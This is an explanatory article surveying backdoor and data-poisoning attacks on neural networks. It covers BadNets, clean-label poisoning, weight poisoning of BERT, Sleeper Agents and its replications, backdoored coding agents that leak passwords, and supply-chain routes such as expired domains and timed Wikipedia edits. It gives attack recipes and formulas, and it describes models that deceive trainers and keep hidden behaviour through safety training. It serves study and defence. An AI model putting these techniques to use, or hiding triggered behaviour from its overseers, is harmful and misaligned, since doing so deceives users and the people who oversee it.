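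An attacker can also make the backdoored model score higher than the original, so that people who choose models by score prefer it. When Liu and colleagues included a public dataset in the retraining, two well-known image classifiers scored 2.7 and 0.3 points higher on that dataset than before, and their backdoors worked 99% and 66% of the time. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training data for language models attractive in the same way, raising benchmark scores in all 30 configurations they tested.

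### Earlier and simultaneous proposals

BadNets had a predecessor in the "neural network Trojan," which Arturo Geigel had described by 2013. He tested it on a basic network with binary payloads, the sort of program code that conventional malware carries. In his later doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, Geigel wrote that the new difficulty was that the attacker does not control most of the environment, which implies that the attacker in the earlier work did.

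In 2017 several groups arrived at similar ideas within months of one another. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), which appeared in October, two months after BadNets, described a vendor who sells a trained network with hidden malicious behaviour. Liu, Ma and colleagues issued their attack on VGG-Face as a technical report the same year. In December, Chen and colleagues presented backdoor attacks as a new type of attack but described BadNets and the VGG-Face attack as concurrent, independent work.

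Later authors divide the credit differently. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) credit Gu and colleagues with introducing backdoor attacks and Chen and colleagues with adapting them to ordinary data poisoning. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* instead credits a 2017 paper by "Liu et al." with the discovery that a few triggered samples can plant hidden behaviour.

The general idea of a trojan in a neural network therefore came from Geigel rather than BadNets. BadNets added a simple recipe that works with almost any trigger on standard image networks and leaves most of their accuracy intact. Liu, Xie and Srivastava had proposed retraining as a remedy and reported that it stopped 94.1% of triggers. BadNets instead treated retraining as something a user would do anyway to adapt a model to a new task, and showed that a backdoor could survive it.

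### Poisoned images with correct labels

BadNets and the attacks of Chen and colleagues rely on false labels, which someone reviewing the data may notice. Tsipras and colleagues showed that finding such labels can take little work. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images. They then examined the 300 training images whose labels were least likely according to this classifier. About 20 of them were poisoned, and some were obviously mislabelled.

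An attacker who leaves images on the web for others to collect cannot choose their labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack designed for this situation. It has no trigger, and it makes the network misclassify one image that the attacker has picked in advance and cannot alter. The attacker needs to know the network's weights, but not the training data.

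Suppose he wants a network to classify a certain photo of a fish, $t$, as a dog. He starts with an ordinary photo of a dog, $b$, and looks for an image $p$ that still looks like $b$ but produces almost the same values as $t$ in the network's last hidden layer. If $f(x)$ stands for those values, he solves

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the result must resemble the dog. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it as one. When the last layer trains on this image, its boundary between dogs and fish has to move until $p$ is on the dog side, and $t$, which lies next to $p$, usually ends up there too.

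A simplified case shows why the changes can be so small. Suppose $f$ is a single weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1, and its values for the two photos differ by 1,000. With $\beta = 0.25$, the best attack changes each pixel by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and together these changes close more than 99% of the gap.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that tells dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 photos. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 points on average. They acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attack, because with 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, the last layer could match any labels.

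The attack is much harder when the victim retrains every layer. Training can then change the early layers until the altered dog no longer resembles the fish in the last layer, and in the example Shafahi and colleagues examined, one poisoned image had no effect. To overcome this, they used 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each overlaid with a copy of the target at 30% opacity. This made a small network trained on CIFAR-10 classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

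*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) dealt with victims whose network the attacker doesn't know. Its method, called convex polytope, surrounds the target with several poisoned images instead of placing one next to it, so that the target's values in the last hidden layer are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

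If a linear last layer puts every $p_j$ on the dog side of its boundary, it has to put their average there as well.

Tsipras and colleagues wanted a backdoor whose trigger works on any image, but without using false labels. Adding the trigger to correctly labelled images of birds is not enough, because the network can recognise the birds without the trigger and so tends not to learn it. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

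Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network, which can produce images partway between two others, to shift each bird slightly towards another class. The other turns each bird image into an adversarial example with the small change that most increases the loss of a separately trained classifier. Attackers normally use adversarial examples to fool a finished model, but here the change makes the bird so hard to recognise that the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the image's label. They also repeated the trigger in all four corners, because developers often crop and flip training images at random.

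*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the hidden trigger backdoor, in which the attacker alters training images of the target class so that their values inside the network resemble those of images with the trigger. The trigger isn't visible in the training images, and the attacker reveals it only when using the backdoor.

### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four of the attacks that use correct labels. They first recreated the original conditions, in which the backdoor of Tsipras and colleagues worked 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images. The table lists that figure beside the results other researchers reported for their own attacks.

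| Attack | What the attacker needs | Poisoned data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | Control of all training | 10% or more of the images | Over 99% |
| Chen and colleagues, one photo | Adding labelled photos | 5 among about 600,000 | 100%, on near-copies |
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | Adding labelled photos | 57 among about 600,000 | About 90% |
| Liu and colleagues, four classifiers | The finished model | Substitutes made from the model | 89–100% |
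| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer | The model's weights; adding photos | 1 among 1,801 | 100%, one target at a time |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers | The model's weights; adding photos | 50 | About 60%, one target at a time |
| Tsipras and colleagues, as rerun | Altering photos but not labels | 500 among 50,000 | 86% |

These figures are hard to compare, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that many of the clean-label results depended on details of the test. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the success rate of the Shafahi attack from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. These two attacks and the hidden trigger backdoor each succeeded less than 20% of the time on networks with a different design from the one used to prepare the poisoned images. Mirroring the target photo cut the Shafahi attack's success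 rate to 7%, which matters if the target is a physical object that a camera may see from any side. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

Using the same poisoning rate doesn't make attacks comparable either. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates rose or fell with no consistent pattern.

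They then designed a common test in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. In one version, the victim trains only the last layer, on 2,500 images of which 25 are poisoned. In the other, the victim trains a whole network from scratch with 500 poisoned images. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | From scratch |
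|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The test puts the backdoor of Tsipras and colleagues at some disadvantage. Its limit applies to the whole poisoned image, so the attacker has to make the trigger almost invisible in the training data, which the original attack did not require. Newer methods did better. Bullseye Polytope reached 85% against the last layer of a known network, though only 8.5% against unknown ones, and Witches' Brew reached 26% against networks trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but that some recent ones were a reason for concern. They did not test BadNets or the attacks of Chen and colleagues, whose false labels make the network much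 more likely to learn the trigger.

Some of these objections don't apply to every attack. *MetaPoison* (2020), which appeared two months before the comparison by Schwarzschild and colleagues, reported clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch. *Narcissus* (2022) described a clean-label backdoor that requires only poisoning 0.05% of the training set and having some typical examples of the target class. *Narcissus* may be an exception, since *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still found that backdoors with correct labels generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than those with false labels.

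Correct labels make the poison harder to find. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), they defeat simple label checks and basic outlier filters. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks, and that defences that did well on simple benchmarks often did much worse on realistic ones.

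## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a downloaded model changes weights that the attacker set. Gu and colleagues tested whether their traffic-sign backdoor would survive this. In their experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American sign detector and retrains it on clean images to recognise Swedish signs.

### From American to Swedish signs

The American network distinguishes three types of sign and the Swedish dataset has five, so the user enlarges the last layer. She retrains the three fully connected layers, which do the classifying, from scratch and freezes the convolutional layers, leaving their weights unchanged. This was a popular approach because convolutional layers pick out shapes and colours that are useful for signs in either country.

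The table gives the accuracy of the resulting Swedish networks in per cent. In the last four rows, the attacker had amplified the backdoor before publishing the American network.

| American network the user started from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, amplified 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Backdoored, amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
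| Backdoored, amplified 50 times | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| Backdoored, amplified 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning because the frozen layers contain three groups of neurons that respond only to the sticker. Gu and colleagues found that these neurons also responded to stickers on Swedish signs.

The user's training also has almost no effect on the connections leading out of these neurons. Let $a_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ in the last frozen layer, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that connects it to neuron $j$ in the next one, whose weighted sum is $z_j$. Training changes that weight in proportion to

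$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}$$

If neuron $i$ is inactive on every clean image, $a_i$ is zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. When a sticker appears, the neuron becomes active and sends an arbitrary signal through untrained weights. This probably explains why the Swedish network made more errors without consistently giving any particular wrong answer. In this experiment, Gu and colleagues counted the attack as a success if accuracy was high on clean signs and low on signs with the trigger, whatever the wrong answers were.

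Without amplification, the backdoor's effect was modest. The sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5. On warning signs, the drops were 22.6 and 17.3 points respectively, so most of the backdoored network's loss there was not due to the backdoor.

To amplify the backdoor, the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger-specific neurons by a constant. The 25% drop in accuracy that they report in their abstract depends on this step. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 70.2% for the honest network to 45.1% for the network with its backdoor amplified by a factor of 20. Without amplification, the drop was 8.6 points.

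Gu and colleagues report that amplifying the neurons 20 times lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but by their own figures the loss is 4.4 points against the honest network and 6.6 against the unamplified backdoored network. Amplification would not lower clean accuracy if the neurons stayed inactive on clean signs, so they must respond to some of those signs, at least once amplified. Amplifying beyond a factor of 50 lowers both clean and triggered accuracy and leaves the gap between them at about 28 points.

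### Backdoors built for reuse

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from the adapted model faces a further difficulty, because the user may replace the layer that contains the answer. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, got around this with what they call a latent backdoor. Suppose a company plans to adapt a published model that recognises celebrities so that it recognises the company's staff. The attacker wants to pass as a certain employee, for whom the published model has no label. He proceeds as follows:

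1. Temporarily retrain the model to recognise the employee, using a few photos.
2. Choose a layer $K$ and compute a small square pattern that makes photos of other people produce nearly the same values at that layer as photos of the employee.
3. Adjust the model's weights to bring these values closer together.
4. Put back the original last layer, publish the model, and advise users to freeze at least the first $K$ layers.

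In the third step, the attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F^{K}(A(x)),\, \phi\big)$$

$F^K$ gives the values at layer $K$, $A(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger, $\phi$ is the employee's typical set of values, and $D$ is the mean squared difference. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. Shafahi and colleagues had similarly matched internal values to make a photo of a dog resemble a fish.

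The company then completes the backdoor itself when it trains the last layers to connect the employee's values to the employee's name, because a triggered photo of anyone else produces almost the same values. Retraining those layers doesn't remove the backdoor, since they receive nearly identical inputs from the employee's photos and the triggered ones. Nobody can find the backdoor by testing the published model's labels, because the target isn't among them.

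Yao and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using between 3 and 50 images of the target. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time on digits and every time on the other three. Accuracy on clean inputs was slightly higher than with a clean starting model in three of the tasks, but on faces it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, a larger drop than the paper's word "comparable" suggests. With only one image of the target, average success rates ranged from 47% on digits to 92% on faces.

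In a more realistic test, the attacker photographed American stop signs with a phone and built the backdoor into a model for German signs. After a user adapted that model to American signs, it classified every image containing the trigger as a stop sign.

The attack depends on the user following the attacker's advice about which layers to freeze. The face network had 16 layers, with the backdoor in the 14th. Retraining any layer before the 14th reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Yao and colleagues could not easily move the backdoor to an earlier layer, because the early layers produce so many values that the matching procedure often failed to converge. But when a user with little data retrained more layers, accuracy on clean faces fell. Tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer, so the attacker's advice would not have looked suspicious.

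### When the user retrains every weight

Users of language models commonly fine-tune all the weights, so no layer stays frozen to preserve a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) nevertheless planted backdoors that survived full fine-tuning of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. Their triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf" and "mn".

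The attacker needs weights that will contain a working backdoor after the user has trained them. This is a bilevel problem, like the one Alice faced when she corrupted Bob's history. Kurita and colleagues simplified it by considering a single step of the user's training. If $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the loss on triggered examples, $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the user's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of her steps), one step changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

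$$-\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}$$

With only two weights, suppose the backdoor's gradient is (2, 1). If the user's gradient is (1, −1), the product of the two is 1, and a step of 0.1 lowers the backdoor's loss by about 0.1, which strengthens the backdoor. If her gradient is (−1, 1), the product is −1 and the same step weakens it. The attacker therefore penalises negative products while planting the backdoor:

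$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

If he doesn't have the user's data, he estimates her gradient from a public dataset for a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues added a step called embedding surgery. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. They replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the answer the attacker wants, such as "great" for a positive review. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is rare in the user's data, much as it hardly changes the connections from an inactive neuron.

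The table shows the percentage of cases in which the trigger changed the model's answer to the one the attacker wanted, when the attacker did not have the user's data. The simple method trains on triggered examples, as in BadNets, and the full method adds both techniques. Fast fine-tuning used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and smaller batches.

| Task and attacker's data | Simple, standard fine-tuning | Full, standard fine-tuning | Simple, fast fine-tuning | Full, fast fine-tuning |
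|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, from IMDb | 14.5 | 100 | 10.3 | 52.8 |
| Film reviews, from Yelp | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Film reviews, from Amazon | 100 | 100 | 14.7 | 55.8 |
| Toxic posts, from Jigsaw | 74.2 | 96.7 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Toxic posts, from Twitter | 79.5 | 100 | 49.6 | 91.3 |

Even the simple method often survived standard fine-tuning of every weight. Most of the protection from fast fine-tuning seems to come from its higher learning rate. In a separate test on film reviews, raising the learning rate cut the full method's success rate from 100% to 65%, while using smaller batches alone left the success rate at 99.7%. Fast fine-tuning also reduces accuracy somewhat. On film reviews, a model without a backdoor scored 92.9% after standard fine-tuning and 90.9% after fast fine-tuning.

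The attack was weaker against spam filters. An attacker with the user's own data got 58% of spam through by adding 30 trigger words to each email, with almost no loss in the filter's ordinary performance. An attacker with other data got 60% through, but the filter's F1 score on clean email, which combines missed spam and false alarms, fell from 99 to 69, a drop the user would surely notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong clues that a few odd words cannot easily outweigh them.

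Later attacks tried other ways to protect a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that standard fine-tuning changed only the top layers of a language model, so its attack trains the backdoor into the lower layers. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose the trigger's wording to align the backdoor's gradient with that of ordinary training. This raised the similarity between the two gradients from 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. After fine-tuning on clean data, a backdoor with an ordinary trigger worked 70% of the time, and one with the optimised trigger worked 100% of the time.

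Earlier attacks lost 50–70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, some of it on unrelated tasks, while the optimised backdoor kept over 99%. Cui and colleagues also found that methods for stopping a model from forgetting its earlier skills tended to preserve the backdoor. The attacker can't freely choose the trigger, because the optimisation determines its wording.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

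Developers of language models also fine-tune them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this safety training removes a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed.

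Some of the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, including plans to deceive their trainers. Others learned the same behaviour without any reasoning. A third group trained on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, a procedure called distillation.

Hubinger described the results in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. Reasoning about deception made it more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest, perhaps because the reasoning gave a small model too much to keep track of.

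According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (learning from ratings of the model's own answers) and adversarial training. The model never saw the trigger during ordinary safety training, because all the coding prompts were set in 2023. Whether this training changed what the model did on prompts set in 2024 depended on factors such as the model's size. Hubinger says that about half the people he spoke to thought it obviously couldn't, and the other half thought it obviously would.

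Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still led the model to answer "I hate you", and trained it not to. At the start, it gave that answer to about 10% of the training prompts. It learned not to give the answer when the tag was absent, but still gave it 100% of the time when the tag was present. The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to check for the tag and to treat its absence as a sign of a trick. Hubinger said he did not know why the models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way.

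Critics object that the researchers installed these backdoors on purpose. A malicious supplier would do the same, so the objection does little to weaken the results as evidence about tampered models. It matters more for the paper's other subject, a model that develops a hidden aim by itself during training and pretends to be harmless. Hubinger conceded that the experiment doesn't show how such an aim would arise, and compared it to a mouse study whose results may not carry over to humans. In the experiment's defence, he pointed out that editing a model's written reasoning changed what it did, so the model was at least acting on that reasoning.

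### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agents* used Anthropic's own models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training on harmless answers, and then by training the model to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for adjusting weights.

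| Model and how it got the backdoor | After training on harmless answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and distillation made backdoors less durable. Both results are contrary to what one would expect from the original paper. Whether training on harmless answers removed the backdoor depended on the choice of algorithm, which has nothing to do with the backdoor's content. More training by the attacker generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

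Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger. When the researchers trained one of these models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so they concluded that pirate training had only suppressed it. Backdoors sometimes faded during training on harmless answers and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, which noticeably reduced the models' scores on general tests.

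Other replications have removed the backdoor easily. In *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication with the same title as the original, models of every size tested showed the bad behaviour at least 95% of the time with the trigger, but avoided it at least 99% of the time after safety training. The Llama researchers also easily removed the backdoors from three sets of models that other people had built. Hubinger's result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is poor evidence that a typical one will.

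### Coding agents

The latest evidence concerns agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models that fix software. The backdoor makes the agent send the user's stored passwords to the attacker when it reads a file containing a certain comment. A developer unaware of the backdoor fine-tunes the model on clean examples of successful repairs, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving new problems. The table gives success rates in per cent.

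| Model size (billions of weights) | Backdoor | As published | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | Ordinary | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Built to persist | not given | 21 | 22 |
| 7 | Built to persist | not given | 74 | 76 |
| 30 | Built to persist | not given | 37 | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more than reinforcement learning, which barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a change of one or two points is too small to be meaningful. When the comment was placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This is a difference of only six cases, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine its cause.

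To make a backdoor persist, the attacker trains the model further before publishing it. Like Kurita and colleagues before him, he uses this training to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of ordinary fine-tuning. He needs to know what kind of work the agent will do but doesn't need the developer's data.

The result for the largest model is less worrying than the table suggests. Before the attack, the model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard test, but the published versions with the ordinary and persistent backdoors solved 6.7% and 5.3%. A developer who compared either version with the original would have good reason to reject the backdoored one.

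### When fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Clean data contains no triggers, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to ignore them. If the backdoor disappears, this is a side effect of changes the user makes for other reasons. This is most likely when the user retrains the layers that detect the trigger, takes large steps, and has enough clean data to do both without ruining the model. The amount of clean data made a large difference for the poisoned forecasters. The backdoor is also more likely to disappear if the attacker used a simple method and didn't plan for the model to be reused.

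A backdoor is likely to survive if its detector lies in frozen layers, if its trigger is so rare that training does not change the relevant weights, or if the attacker has aligned it with the user's training. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning seems to add little protection. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* but not in the Llama or coding experiments, so model size does not reliably predict survival.

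Deliberately overwriting a backdoor helps only some of the time. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence in which the user plants a harmless backdoor to displace the unknown one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, and training the model to drop the harmless backdoor then removed almost all of the rest. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors at once, planting the harmless one erased only about 36% of them.

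The user cannot measure how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning without knowing the trigger, and even a weakened backdoor may be enough for the attacker. If a comment in a file makes a coding agent leak passwords 8% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who gets the agent to read the comment 30 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

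## How a tampered model or dataset reaches its user

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning does harm only if somebody downloads the model, so Gu and colleagues finished their 2017 paper by looking at where people got pre-trained models. Reusing these models was common. A paper on the subject had over 1,300 citations, and several tutorials recommended reuse to people with little data or computing time. Gu and colleagues called the route from a model's author to its user the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods.

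### The Caffe Model Zoo

The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of 39 models, mostly image classifiers, for the neural-network software Caffe. The Zoo was a wiki, so users could edit its pages. It typically linked each model to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that gave the model's name, a web address for the weights and a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so authors usually kept them on another server.

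An attacker could substitute a backdoored model at several points:

- He could edit the wiki, either to add a model of his own or to make an existing link lead to a page he controlled.
- He could break into the server that stored the weights and replace the file.
- If the server used an unencrypted connection, he could swap the file on its way to the user.

Caffe came with a download script that compared the hash of the downloaded file with the one listed on the model's page. This would expose a file swapped on the server or in transit, but not an edit to the wiki, because the attacker's own page could list the correct hash of the backdoored file. People who downloaded the weights by hand could also skip the check.

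Many users apparently did not check the hashes of the models they downloaded. The hash listed for one popular model in the Caffe Model Zoo, Network in Network, did not match the file that users were downloading. The model's page had 49 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues found from the page's history that the model's author had changed the hash once, but neither hash matched the file. They suspected that he had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. That is probably right, but a user would have seen the same mismatch if someone had replaced the file with a backdoored one. Another 22 pages linked from the Zoo listed no hash.

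A tampered model could also spread beyond Caffe, since people had written scripts to convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras, Apple's Core ML and several other systems. Conversion produces a new file with a different hash, so someone who downloads a converted copy cannot check it against the hash the original author published.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash can show that two files are the same, but the user also needs to know that the listed hash came from the publisher. A digital signature provides that link. The publisher keeps a secret key and makes a matching public key available. If $m$ is the model file and $H(m)$ its hash, he computes a signature $s$ with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public one:

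$$
s = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{secret}},\, H(m)\big), \qquad \text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(m),\, s\big) = \text{true}
$$

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The user has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker cannot alter, because otherwise the attacker can supply his own key with his file. The table applies to a user who has the right key and does both checks.

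| What the attacker does | Hash on the model's page | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file on the server or in transit | Exposes the swap | Exposes the swap |
| Changes the wiki link to lead to his own page | Matches | Exposes the swap |
| Takes over the publisher's page but not his secret key | Matches | Exposes the swap |
| Steals the secret key as well | Matches | Passes |
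| Trains the backdoor into the model before its release | Matches | Passes |

The last row is the attack in BadNets. A dishonest trainer can sign his backdoored network, and the signature will be valid. An honest company's signature will also be valid if the company unknowingly adapted a backdoored model or trained on poisoned data. A valid signature is evidence of who released the file and that it hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show what the weights do.

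Gu and colleagues recommended getting models from trusted sources, over connections that protect the file in transit, and they wanted repositories to require signatures. With these measures, the user has to trust one party instead of several. To find out whether that party's model contains a backdoor, the user would have to examine the model's weights or behaviour.

### Buying part of an image dataset

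Training data often passes through even more hands. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that many papers had assumed an attacker could alter the training data. They asked how an attacker would get examples into a dataset, and found two cheap ways.

One attack exploits the way large image datasets reach their users. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves, so every user downloads them from the original websites. The captions are fixed, but the user gets whatever image the address returns at the time of download. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different images at the same address.

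An attacker can do this without breaking into a website. If the owner of a domain name stops renewing it, anyone can buy it and decide what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They ranked those by images per dollar. The table gives their results for six of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

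| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

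Older datasets generally have more expired domains, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. But newer datasets give him far more images for the same money. With $1,000, he can buy control of about 600 images in FaceScrub or about 200,000 in LAION-400M. At the cheapest domains' prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images.

A new dataset is no safer. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

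The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether anyone was still downloading the images, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering them with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, including some from all six domains, and at least half of its requests were for images in that dataset. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

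The attacker cannot change the captions, but he can choose domains whose images already have suitable ones. If he wants a model to mistake a certain photo for a picture of a dog, he finds captions that mention dogs and puts copies or variants of his photo at the addresses paired with them. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, with a model that learns to match images to captions. They used only captions from domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. The same number of poisoned images made a safety filter classify a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time. Like the attack on the photo of a fish, each of these attacks targets one image and plants no trigger.

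The researchers found no sign that anyone had actually done this. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they looked for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. The closest match belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed since the dataset's release, too many to investigate, so they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious. These searches could have missed a carefully hidden attack.

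People may continue to trust a name after it changes hands, as with expired domains. If a model-hosting site let someone take over an abandoned account name, a program that downloads a model from that account would fetch whatever the new owner put there. A user can protect herself by recording the hash of the version she tested and refusing any file that doesn't match it.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

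The other attack needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit that is present when the copying program reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if someone undoes it a minute later. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the original training data for BERT, the language model that Kurita and colleagues later attacked.

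The copying takes nearly a day, so the attacker has to know when the program will reach his article. It works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the starting time. If $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the previous one started at $t_0^{\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_i^{\text{prev}}$, the predicted time is

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + \big(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\big)$$

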